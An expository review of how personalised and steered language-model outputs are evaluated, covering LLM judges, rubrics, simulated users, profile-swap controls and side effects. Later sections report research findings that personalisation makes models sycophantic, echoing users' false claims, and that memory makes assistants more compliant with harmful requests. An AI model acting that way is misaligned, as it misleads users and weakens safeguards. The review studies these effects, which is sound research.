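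Suppose a judge agrees with the annotators' majority on 90% of pairs, as Li and colleagues found, and the majority predicts the user's choice on 63% of pairs, as in the survey task. The judge could then match the user's choice on anywhere from 53% to 73% of pairs. The figure is 53% if the majority is right on all of the 10% of pairs where it and the judge differ, and 73% if the majority is wrong on all of them.

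Agreement also depends on what the annotators have to decide. For the RPEval benchmark, Feng, Gan and colleagues gave two annotators the same guidelines as their GPT-4.1 judge and asked them to rate the severity of specific errors. The judge's ratings agreed with theirs at a weighted κ of 0.87, a measure that penalises near misses less than larger disagreements. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also gave its annotators the judge's guidelines. The judge's agreement with six annotators ranged from 71% to 97%, though each figure comes from only 34 cases.

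*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) asked three annotators how strongly they preferred a personalised response to a generic one, given the user's relevant attributes. Agreement between the annotators was low (weighted κ = 0.31). The paper describes this as reasonable for a subjective question, and it may be, but the average of such ratings doesn't closely match any one annotator's judgments.

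Shared guidelines probably explain much of this difference. They let a judge and an annotator answer the same question, such as whether a study plan awards badges, and the high agreement shows that the judge answers it correctly. This makes the judge useful for the violation tests in PrefEval, where the preference is known. The agreement doesn't show that the judge can tell which of two badge-free plans this user would enjoy more.

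### Do judges agree with one another?

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (April 2026) had several LLM judges compare answers to programming problems from the point of view of four invented users, such as a beginner and an advanced developer. The judges agreed on 78% of comparisons, with a κ of 0.39. This is moderate agreement at best, even though the judges all had the same description of the user.

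Six graduate students agreed with the judges more often, on 89% of comparisons (κ = 0.78). But these were easy cases, because Itzhak and colleagues showed the students only comparisons on which at least two judges had agreed, and left out long answers. The students also saw just 32 different comparisons.

The gap is most serious for personalised prompts. On the original benchmark problems, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, only 3% of the time for the beginner. When Itzhak and colleagues rewrote the problems as a beginner might ask them, GPT-5.1 won 77% of the time. This reversal is the paper's main finding, but only eight of the human comparisons used personalised prompts. Agreement on those eight was low, a result Itzhak and colleagues call inconclusive.

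Judges can disagree about how common a problem is but agree about which group of responses has more of it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had three judges check the same responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. One judge found it in 42% of responses, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31%, and κ between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. But all three agreed on whether it was more common in the responses people had preferred or in those they had rejected.

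Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rescored over 10,000 responses with a second judge. Its scores differed from the first judge's by about one point on a ten-point scale, but it ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.945. A developer can therefore trust a judge's comparison of two methods more than its score for either one, and shouldn't compare scores from different judges. It also helps to judge each pair of responses in both orders, as Itzhak and colleagues did, because judges may favour whichever response comes first.

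### Rubrics for one user

Instead of asking a judge for an overall impression, a tester can give it criteria chosen for the user. *PREF*, from August 2025, generates these criteria in three steps:

1. A language model lists what any good answer to the question should do.
2. It reorders the list to fit the user's profile, and adds criteria that are missing.
3. It scores the answer against the resulting rubric.

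For the Spanish study plan, the first step might produce "covers both speaking and listening" and "fits into a normal week". The second would add "contains no points, badges or streaks" and put it near the top. The paper also requires that factual errors count against a response, however well it fits the user.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, the first step produced about ten general criteria per question, and the second added fewer than one on average. These additions matter because they include the user's dislikes. About a quarter of them contained words such as "dislike" or "avoid", while none of the general criteria did.

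This finding conflicts with the paper's assumption that a complete answer would satisfy everyone if people had unlimited attention. A longer plan that includes badges along with everything else is worse for a user who dislikes badges, however patient they are. The assumption may hold for someone who just wants the most relevant points first.

*PREF* relies on PrefEval's existing labels and explanations and collects no new human ratings. On 200 multiple-choice questions, the personalised step improved accuracy for three of the four models tested but not for LLaMA 3 70B, which did about as well with the general rubric. The paper also compared two orderings of the criteria, one based on the user's preference and one based on PrefEval's explanation of the correct answer. The Pearson correlation between them was 0.62 with GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.47 with LLaMA 3 70B. Since each explanation concerns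 the same preference, this mostly tests how consistently the model interprets two descriptions of it.

The practical advantage of a rubric is that the user can read and correct it. They could cross out a wrong criterion or add a missing one in a minute, much less time than it would take to rate dozens of responses. These edits would also replace some of the model's guesses about the user with the user's own statements, though the user may still dislike a response that meets every criterion they approved.

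### Asking the users themselves

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) introduced PReF and evaluated personalised responses with real users. PReF treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards, so it only has to learn the person's weights. It estimates them from about ten of the person's choices between pairs of responses, selecting the pairs that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

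*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that personalised GPT-4o responses had a 67% win rate against the model's default ones. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated a large pool of responses with randomly chosen attributes and picked the one that best matched the person's weights. This is a form of best-of-N, so the study tests decoding-time personalisation directly.

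This is better evidence of user satisfaction than any overlap score or LLM judge. It also contrasts with PReF's near-chance reward-model accuracy on Pref-LaMP, although that test used a modified version of PReF and a very different task. However, the default response didn't go through any selection, so some of the wins might come from choosing generally better responses from a large pool, which a global reward model could also do.

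*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) reports two studies of a proactive assistant, both with the same 34 people. The assistant decides for itself when to offer help. It was trained with simulated users and then adapts to each person through activation steering.

In the first study, each participant saw ten pairs of responses to everyday situations drawn from 40 illustrated stories. One response came from the personalised assistant and the other from a baseline, in random order. Participants chose the personalised response 62% of the time, but the assistant had adapted it to invented personas whose preferences the participants didn't know. The result therefore shows that participants often found the personalised responses more appropriate in general, not that the assistant had adapted to their preferences.

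The sample was also small for an effect of this size, so Xuan and colleagues treat the result as descriptive. They calculate that about 32 people are enough to detect a preference of around 74%, if each person counts as one observation. By the same formula, detecting a preference of 62% would take about 130 people.

The second study did adapt the assistant to the participants. Everyone went through ten interactions and rated each one for timing, intrusiveness, usefulness, relevance and respect for their autonomy. Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

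- The static version kept the same average preferences throughout.
- The adaptive version updated its steering after each round of feedback.
- The mixed version alternated between adaptive and static responses.

The researchers hid the study's purpose by telling participants that it compared assistants with different preset personalities. Afterwards, the adaptive group gave higher average ratings than the static group for trust, comfort, satisfaction and how much the assistant seemed to change and adapt. The mixed group's ratings were generally in between.

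This design suits an evaluation of personalisation much better, because the people who gave the feedback also judged the result. The static version is a good baseline because it had the same training and lacked only the adaptation. But each group had only about eleven people, and they reacted to stories about someone's day rather than to interruptions in their own. Xuan and colleagues again treat the differences as descriptive.

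Participants responded well when the assistant seemed to take their feedback into account, even when its new behaviour wasn't ideal. Their satisfaction may therefore partly reflect the pleasure of being listened to, and a larger sample wouldn't remove this problem. A later blind comparison of individual responses by the same person would help to separate that pleasure from a better fit to their preferences.

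### What can simulated users replace?

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a given profile. It can rate thousands of responses without fatigue, and the tester can repeat the same conversation with a different steering method. Xuan and colleagues gave each of 1,000 simulated people 100 opportunities to interact, and extended some tests to 500 interactions to see whether steering became unstable. Doing this with volunteers would be very expensive.

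But the results depend heavily on which model simulates the user. Xuan and colleagues tested one trained assistant with three simulators. In the table, quality is the simulated user's average rating, and timing is the share of moments when the assistant's decision to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user found acceptable. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Model playing the user | Quality | Timing |
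|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The users simulated by Llama gave the highest quality ratings, although the assistant's timing suited them worst. The timing suited the GPT-4.1 users well, probably because GPT-4.1 had also produced most of the assistant's training data. None of these numbers is a good estimate of real people's satisfaction. Xuan and colleagues use them only to compare methods under controlled conditions, and even a comparison is more convincing if it holds for several simulators.

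Training on 100 simulated personas instead of 10 improved the assistant's timing and quality scores, but increasing the number to 1,000 brought no further overall gain. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the additional personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. Five human raters judged 92% of a sample of the simulated examples usable or borderline, but a plausible example may not match how any particular person would behave.

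Simulated users are most useful when the tester decides what the user wants. If the profile rules out badges, for example, the tester can have a simulated user ask for study plans in hundreds of ways and see when the steering fails. Finding out what a real person wants is harder, because the simulator has to infer it from a profile, as an LLM judge does. Dong and colleagues' survey results suggest that such inferences can be inaccurate.

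Real users also give feedback that is hard to interpret. Someone who ignores a suggestion may dislike it or may just be busy. Xuan and colleagues' assistant counts silence as a rejection, which they acknowledge is an approximation. They also point out that many people don't yet have settled expectations of a proactive assistant, so what they want may change as they use it. A test that uses a fixed profile can't measure whether a steering method will keep up with such changes.

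## How can one tell that the change is specific to the user?

Steering can raise a user's score without personalising anything. If a method makes every study plan clearer, a user who hates gamified learning will probably rate theirs higher, but so would anyone else. An improvement is specific to a user only to the extent that it depends on using that user's profile rather than another's.

Suppose one user dislikes gamified learning and another enjoys it, and both rate ordinary study plans 5 out of 10. Methods A and B each generate plans for both users, first with the user's own profile and then with the other user's.

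| Method | User | Unsteered | Own profile | Other user's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dislikes games | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| A | Enjoys games | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B | Dislikes games | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| B | Enjoys games | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Both methods raise the average score from 5 to 6. Method A does this with either profile, whereas Method B does it only with the right one, so only B's gain is specific to the user. The wrong profile lowers B's score to 4, which makes the gap between its right-profile and wrong-profile scores 2 points, twice what users gain. A fair test therefore needs the score without personalisation as well as the scores with each profile.

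### Choosing what to compare with

Each control rules out a different explanation for a good result.

| If the user's own profile does better than | Then the result isn't explained by |
|---|---|
| No steering | The base model already writing text this good |
| A global reward model with the same search | Choosing text that is better for everyone |
| Another user's profile | Having any profile at all |
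| Profiles shuffled among users many times | A lucky choice of the other user |
| The same steering direction, reversed | Any change of that size to the model |

Comparing against a global reward model matters most for best-of-N, because choosing by any sensible score should improve on a single draw. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026) estimated people's tastes from about 115,000 comparisons on Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers. They then chose among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,000 simulated users. Choosing by the average user's taste beat a single answer 56% of the time, and choosing by the individual's own taste beat it 61% of the time. The gains in reward were 0.32 and 0.55, so more than half of the apparent benefit of personalised selection was not specific to the user.

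Steering through the prompt was much more specific to the user. Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini up to four instructions describing each of 100 simulated users' tastes, such as a preference for tables. When scored by the intended user's tastes, the steered answers beat unsteered ones 68% of the time. This fell to 49% under the average user's tastes, and under a different user's tastes the average gain was about zero. However, the study used the same estimated tastes to write the instructions and to score the answers. Links also accounted for 42% of the gain, and the scoring model gives credit for a link even if it doesn't work.

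### Another user's profile also changes the topic

Another user's history usually covers different subjects, so swapping it in can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to preferences. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this effect on an older LaMP task, sorting news articles into categories. They kept a 3B language model fixed and trained an add-on that compresses six articles from a user's history into a short input for the model.

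| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% |
| None, with an add-on trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, removed only for the test | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowers the score by 10.1 percentage points. With the user's own history, however, the model scores only 2.3 points higher than with an add-on trained to work without one. Most of the drop therefore comes from the wrong history misleading the model, so the drop overstates the degree of personalisation. Romanova and colleagues reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random user's by supplying only the category labels of past articles.

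The advantage is even smaller for people the add-on hasn't seen in training. Using their own history was 0.65 points better than using a similar user's, with an uncertainty interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

A very similar user can be a poor control because they may share the preference being tested. If our user dislikes gamified learning, for example, the profile of someone else who dislikes it should produce an equally good plan. A random user's profile tends to make steering look more specific to the user than it is, and a very similar user's can make it look less specific, so it makes sense to report results for both.

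Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, match single records instead of whole histories. They replace one of the user's past records in the prompt with other people's records on similar subjects, chosen without looking at how those people responded. Suppose adding a researcher's own past title raises the log-probability of their real next title by 0.30 per token, and matched titles from other researchers raise it by 0.24 on average. Then only 0.06 of the gain is specific to the researcher, and the other 0.24 comes from showing the model a relevant example. The same test would help explain why retrieved examples worked so well on Pref-LaMP.

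### UPSHIFT's matched and reversed directions

UPSHIFT, the activation-steering method that learns from revision requests, has one of the more thorough tests of user specificity. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues created 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles. Each user held 60 conversations with Qwen3-8B and another 60 with Qwen3-32B, and UPSHIFT computed a direction for each user from these conversations. The steered models then answered questions on ten new topics per user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged pairs of answers using the user's profile, with the method behind each answer hidden.

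Wang and colleagues converted the judgements into Elo ratings, a system from chess. A gap between two ratings implies a win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 units of reward. Equal ratings imply a win rate of 50%, and a 100-point lead implies 64%.

| Comparison | Qwen3-8B: gap | Implied win rate | Qwen3-32B: gap | Implied win rate |
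|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best steered version over unsteered | 241 | 80% | 250 | 81% |
| User's own direction over other users' | 32–72 | 55–60% | 37–105 | 55–65% |
| Best direction over its reverse | 240 | 80% | 282 | 84% |

The second row is the test of specificity. Its gaps were positive in every configuration, but much smaller than those in the first row. If the ratings are comparable, another user's direction would still beat the unsteered 8B model by about 170 points, which is a win rate of 73%. Most of UPSHIFT's improvement may therefore be generic. This inference is rough because the first row covers all 40 users and the second only five. A direct test would steer everyone with the average of all the users' directions.

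The reversal test subtracts a user's direction instead of adding it. The large gaps between the two make it unlikely that any disturbance of the same size would have worked as well, but they don't show that the direction is personal. If every user's direction made answers more concrete, reversing it would make them vaguer, and nearly everyone would prefer the original. The test also didn't include the unsteered model, so part of the gap may come from the reversed direction making answers worse than no steering would. Wang and colleagues list random directions among their controls but report no result for them.

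The mismatched sample is small, since Wang and colleagues tried directions from five other users for each of the five target users. Individual ratings are also noisy. Under the Elo settings they used, one win between equally rated versions moves their ratings 32 points apart, as much as the smallest reported gap. Averaging reduces this noise, but five people can't represent many kinds of taste.

The simulator had to invent how users like their answers, because the LinkedIn profiles describe only their careers. The judge read the same profiles, so a high rating may only reflect a language model's idea of the person, as in Drift's tests. A strength of the design is that every user's conversation topics came from the same random source, so using another user's direction shouldn't cause the large change of topic that affected the news task.

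### One pool of candidates, several profiles

Best-of-N allows an especially clean test, because a tester can generate the candidates once and then choose among them with different profiles. Slanina (2026) did this with 200 PRISM prompts in *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight candidates per prompt in each of four runs. Each participant's profile was an estimate of their sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, based on the responses they had rated poorly.

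The error is the average difference between the toxicity scores of the chosen response and those of the response the participant preferred in PRISM. The table shows results for two formulas that measure how far a candidate is from the profile. The second accounts for overlap between kinds of toxicity.

| Profile used to choose | Error × 1,000, simple distance | Error × 1,000, adjusted distance |
|---|---|---|
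| The participant's own | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| Other participants', shuffled | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| The average participant's | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| None (random choice) | 18.9 | 18.9 |

Choosing with the participant's own profile reduced the error by 28% and 23% compared with a single unsteered response, which had an error of 19.8. But shuffled profiles did practically as well, so these reductions aren't evidence of personalisation. On the adjusted distance, both the participant's own profile and a stranger's clearly beat an average profile, so comparison with an average profile can't replace shuffling.

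Slanina then counted boundary violations, which are cases where the chosen response is more toxic than the one the participant preferred, on a kind of toxicity to which that participant was more sensitive than most. With the simple distance, the violation rate was 41.2% for participants' own profiles and 44.5% for shuffled ones, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The evidence was weaker for the adjusted distance, and two LLM judges that chose from the same candidates showed no such effect.

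The average error can miss a violation because it treats errors in both directions alike. If the participant preferred a response with a toxicity of 0.10, choices at 0.06 and 0.14 have the same error, but only the second is a violation. The average also includes kinds of toxicity that the participant isn't especially sensitive to.

The new measure also has a weakness, because a selector could do well on it by always choosing the least toxic candidate. Shuffling partly guards against this by keeping the same mix of strict and lenient profiles. But the selector uses each profile to reduce the same kinds of toxicity that the measure checks, so the result is good evidence that the selector responds to individual profiles and much weaker evidence that participants would notice or care. Slanina also acknowledges that the profiles mostly reflect how much toxic text people saw, and to a lesser extent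 how they reacted to it.

Averages over users can hide effects in the same way. If steering raises half the users' scores by a point and lowers the other half's by a point, the average gain is zero.

Breaking results down by user can also mislead when each person has only a few test items. In the news task, which had about five items per user, a tenth of the users seemed to account for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories. Romanova and colleagues redistributed the results at random, as if the underlying effect were the same for everyone. The effect was almost as concentrated as before, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of 0.758, compared with 0.761 originally. The apparent minority of strongly affected users was therefore probably noise.

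### Do users' texts differ in the right way?

A tester can compare different users' texts with one another instead of swapping profiles. *PerSEval* (Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues, 2024) does this for summaries of the same news article. In its example, Alice follows the suffering of civilians in a war and Bob follows the fighting, so they should get different summaries of an article that covers both.

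Let X be the distance between the summaries that two users wanted, and Y the distance between the summaries they got. Leaving out some weights, the first part of PerSEval is:

responsiveness = average over pairs of users of min(X, Y) / max(X, Y)

If the summaries users want are 0.6 apart, identical generated summaries score 0, generated summaries 0.3 apart score 0.5, and generated summaries 0.6 apart score 1. An improvement that gives every user the same better summary still scores 0.

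A system that sent Alice's summary to Bob and Bob's to Alice would also get full marks for responsiveness, because the distance between the two summaries stays the same. PerSEval therefore multiplies responsiveness by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when the summaries are far from what the users wanted. With the published settings, a summary of average accuracy gets a factor close to zero unless all the summaries of that article are about equally accurate, so a system's score can depend on its few best summaries.

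Dasgupta and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between PerSEval and human judgement across ten summarisation systems. For the human judgement, 169 students rated how similar pairs of summaries were, while automatic measures supplied the accuracy part. The correlation therefore supports PerSEval's way of comparing differences, but not the claim that users prefer summaries with higher scores. It also depends on how PerSEval measures distance, since versions based on ROUGE-L often ranked the systems in an order unrelated to the human-based ranking.

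Chatterjee, Golhar and colleagues (2026) trained a module that corrects a system's compressed record of a user's history. In *Not All Is Lost*, they tested it on personalised headlines, using both PerSEval and ordinary quality scores. The method isn't purely decoding-time, but the results show how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. The table gives relative changes after the correction, using a version of PerSEval based on ROUGE-L.

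| System writing the headlines | ROUGE-L | PerSEval |
|---|---|---|
| IMPerSumm | −2.7% | +25.2% |
| Walk2Pers | +6.6% | +15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +41.6% | +12.6% |
| DeepSeek-32B | +53.2% | +5.1% |

DeepSeek-32B improved most by ROUGE-L and IMPerSumm got slightly worse, but PerSEval ranks the four systems' improvements in the opposite order. DeepSeek-32B's headlines moved much closer to what users had written, but most of that improvement was probably not specific to the user. IMPerSumm's 25% gain on PerSEval is harder to interpret, because PerSEval scores for such systems can be very low, and a small absolute change to a low score is a large percentage change.

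PerSEval also needs several users' own versions of the same text. The headline dataset has about four per article, but an email in one user's inbox has a reply only from that user. For study plans, a tester could collect these versions by asking several people to edit the same draft.

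## What side effects and costs does steering have?

Steering can give users what they asked for but also change things they didn't ask about. A study plan steered to leave out badges may also be shorter, stiffer or less accurate than the unsteered one, and a score based only on whether badges appear won't reflect these changes.

### Splitting the error in two

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, show such changes by representing each text as a vector of scores from 0 to 1, one for each attribute. They use fixed rules to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A user's request sets target scores, and the steering error is the straight-line distance between these and the scores of the model's text.

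Suppose an article has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, so the goal is (0.7, 0.5). The model's rewrite scores (0.5, 0.8). It is 0.2 too easy and 0.3 too formal, so the steering error is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36.

The steering error alone doesn't show whether the model did too little of what the user asked or changed something else. Chang and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

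miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested direction / size of the actual change

In the example, the user requested a change of 0.4 and the rewrite stopped 0.2 short, so miscalibration is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The rewrite moved 0.36 in total, including 0.3 in formality, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.36, or 0.83.

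A second rewrite at (0.34, 0.5) would have the same steering error of 0.36, but a miscalibration of 0.9, because it hardly changes the article, and an orthogonality of 0, because it has no side effects. Stronger steering might fix the second rewrite but would probably make the first even more formal.

To apply this to personalisation, a tester can use the unsteered response as the starting point. The goal should allow for changes that follow from the preference itself. For example, removing a badge scheme from a study plan will usually make the plan shorter.

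### Side effects of ordinary requests

Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite 64 texts towards 32 goals each, with prompts such as "make this slightly longer and much more formal". Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random. Its median orthogonality, a measure of unrequested changes, was 0.718, the lowest of any model tested. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but orthogonality barely improved.

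The 0.718 figure probably overstates how much the model changed attributes that the request didn't mention. Each request covered three of the four attributes, and orthogonality also rises when the model gets the balance between requested changes wrong. If a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality, and the model makes exactly the right change to difficulty but none to formality, orthogonality is 0.71 even though the model changed nothing else.

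A narrower test gives clearer evidence of side effects. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as well. Its median steering error was also higher when difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when they had to move together (0.404). A user who wants demanding but chatty explanations is therefore likely to get worse results than one who wants demanding and formal ones.

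Better prompts didn't solve the problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific editing instructions and dropping a warning not to change anything else reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. But orthogonality stayed high under every prompt.

Best-of-N worked better. The best of four responses from Llama-3.1-8B had a median steering error of 0.404, lower than a single response from any model tested, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. Each further doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031. These results show what a perfect selector could achieve with this model's responses, because the selector used the evaluation metric itself, steering error, to choose the best one. A learned reward model would sometimes overrate a response and choose it over a better one.

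Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning to reduce the steering error. This changes the model's weights, so it isn't decoding-time steering. They used only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each request in the test below changed one of them. The table gives means.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
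| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training brought the model much closer to the goals but didn't reduce side effects. Orthogonality was low before training partly because the model often did very little, and in 13% of cases it copied the source text. Copying has no side effects, so orthogonality is only meaningful alongside miscalibration.

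Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in orthogonality between requests that follow the usual association and harder requests that go against it. But most of this came from the easier requests getting worse, from 0.216 to 0.322, while the harder ones improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

### Why compare methods at equal coherence?

Most steering methods have a strength setting, and stronger steering tends to do more damage. Chen and colleagues tested PAD, which steers towards a preference described in text. They found that increasing the reward weight raised the reward scores at first, but the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness fell once the weight was too large. One method can therefore look better than another just because its developers used a stronger setting and didn't measure the damage.

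*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) deals with this by adjusting each method's strength until an LLM judge rates the methods' text as equally coherent, then comparing how strongly the text shows the target trait. It makes this comparison at a coherence score of 80 out of 100 and again at the score that prompting reached. The traits were "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating". The table shows average trait scores out of 100 for four activation-steering methods and prompting, all with Qwen2.5-7B.

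| Method | At coherence 80 | At prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained direction, one layer | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| PSR, all layers | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

Difference in means subtracts average hidden states, much as style vectors and UPSHIFT do. At coherence 80 it has a higher trait score than prompting, so it appears to steer better if coherence is ignored. When its text has to be as coherent as prompting's, it achieves less than half as much and drops below the trained direction. The choice of coherence level can therefore reverse the ranking of two steering methods.

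PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's own method. They noticed that a prompt changes the hidden states a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary activation steering applies the same strength at every token. PSR learns to imitate the prompt's pattern. At equal coherence, the all-layer version scored higher than prompting on all three models tested, but by only about a point on two of them.

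Combining steering with prompting can work better than either alone. For formatting instructions with Gemma-2-9B, adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1% and left coherence almost unchanged. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

### Relevance, capability and safety

Text can be coherent and still be off-topic, wrong or unsafe. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics for evaluating steering. One measures how clearly the text expresses a target concept. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the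 training data.

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Most were activation-steering methods, with prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning as baselines. They didn't test reward-guided decoding or best-of-N, so the results don't directly apply to methods such as PAD or REAR.

No activation-steering method expressed the target concepts more strongly than the best prompting baseline without causing larger side effects on average. This was true even of the all-layer version of PSR, which beats prompting on an earlier benchmark that measures only the target concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows part of the trade-off for the 2B model on English prompts. An LLM judge scored each quality from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model.

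| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

This test's design causes some loss of relevance, because the model has to work a concept into answers to instructions that may be unrelated to it. A preference about study plans should reduce relevance less when the question is about study plans. But the same loss could appear in ordinary use if a steering method applies a preference where it doesn't belong.

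In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods expressed the target concept about as strongly as in English, but the side effects were often worse. With the difference-in-means method, for example, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A developer who tests steering only in English could therefore underestimate the side effects for users of other languages.

To summarise side effects, Yang and colleagues rescale and average the eleven changes. All-layer PSR had an average loss of 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one, on a scale where 1 would mean complete collapse on every measure. But an average loss of 0.09 could mean that every measure fell by nine percentage points, or that one collapsed completely while the other ten stayed the same, so someone who cares about resistance to harmful requests should look at that result separately.

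### Safety costs of training and of memory

Safety can also suffer when developers train a reward model for one person. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences on three datasets, one of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and two of synthetic preferences. Where users strongly disagreed, the methods' performance differed by up to 36%.

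Dong and colleagues looked for what they call a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability. They took a reward model already trained to recognise safe and well-reasoned answers, fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a general collection of preference pairs. Its performance on safety and reasoning hardly changed after fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries, where users mostly agreed, but fell by as much as 20% after fine-tuning on the two synthetic datasets.

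This result is about training, not decoding. The paper describes the test for only one of the eight methods, individual fine-tuning, and the test measures how reward models rank existing answers, not what a steered model generates. The result is still a warning for reward-guided decoding, because a reward model that no longer scores unsafe answers lower can't steer the output away from them. The base model would often still give those answers a low probability, so the loss of safety in the generated text could be smaller.

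Safety can also get worse without any training. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared the same kinds of assistant with and without memory of their users. The memories were harmless, but the assistants with memory complied with harmful requests more often in most categories. Safety generally fell more in systems that stored detailed records of past conversations than in those that stored abstract summaries. A developer who steers with retrieved history should therefore repeat the safety tests with that history in the prompt.

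User information can also affect the substance of ordinary answers. *DRIFTLENS* (Reddy, 2026) found that adding attributes such as age, occupation or disability to the prompt changed the values that four models appealed to in their reasoning, even when the final answers remained plausible. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models whose answers to factual questions match what the user said earlier instead of the truth. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* adds that personalisation can narrow the range of answers and leave out useful alternatives.

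### Does personalisation make models too agreeable?

Suppose the user who can't stand gamified learning insists that streaks have never helped anyone learn. A good assistant would leave streaks out of the study plan without endorsing the claim. Endorsing it would be sycophancy, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* defines as inappropriate agreement. The paper looks for sycophancy in preference data, in training with LLM judges and in personalised prompts.

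Human preferences are a weaker cause of agreeableness in models than people often assume. In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable of two responses somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, but it reached 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 10.6 in a third dataset, HH-RLHF. It was often largest where agreement was right, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

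When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena showed a 23.4-point gap in favour of the more agreeable response, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena could therefore learn to reward agreement with such claims, where agreement does harm. The study examined only the data and didn't train a model to check this.

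In the experiment with LLM judges, the researchers did train a 3-billion-parameter model, using rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, or the opposites of those values. Emphasising the values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of responses, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. The difference of 2.95 percentage points shows that emphasising certain values can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how often it does, because the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

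Personalised prompts had the largest effect. The researchers gave 14 models questions designed to invite agreement from particular invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the harm was specific to the user.

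The effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Long conversations that revealed a user's personality also increased agreement, even without a profile. An equally long conversation about science, mathematics and coding slightly reduced agreement, so the extra length doesn't explain the increase.

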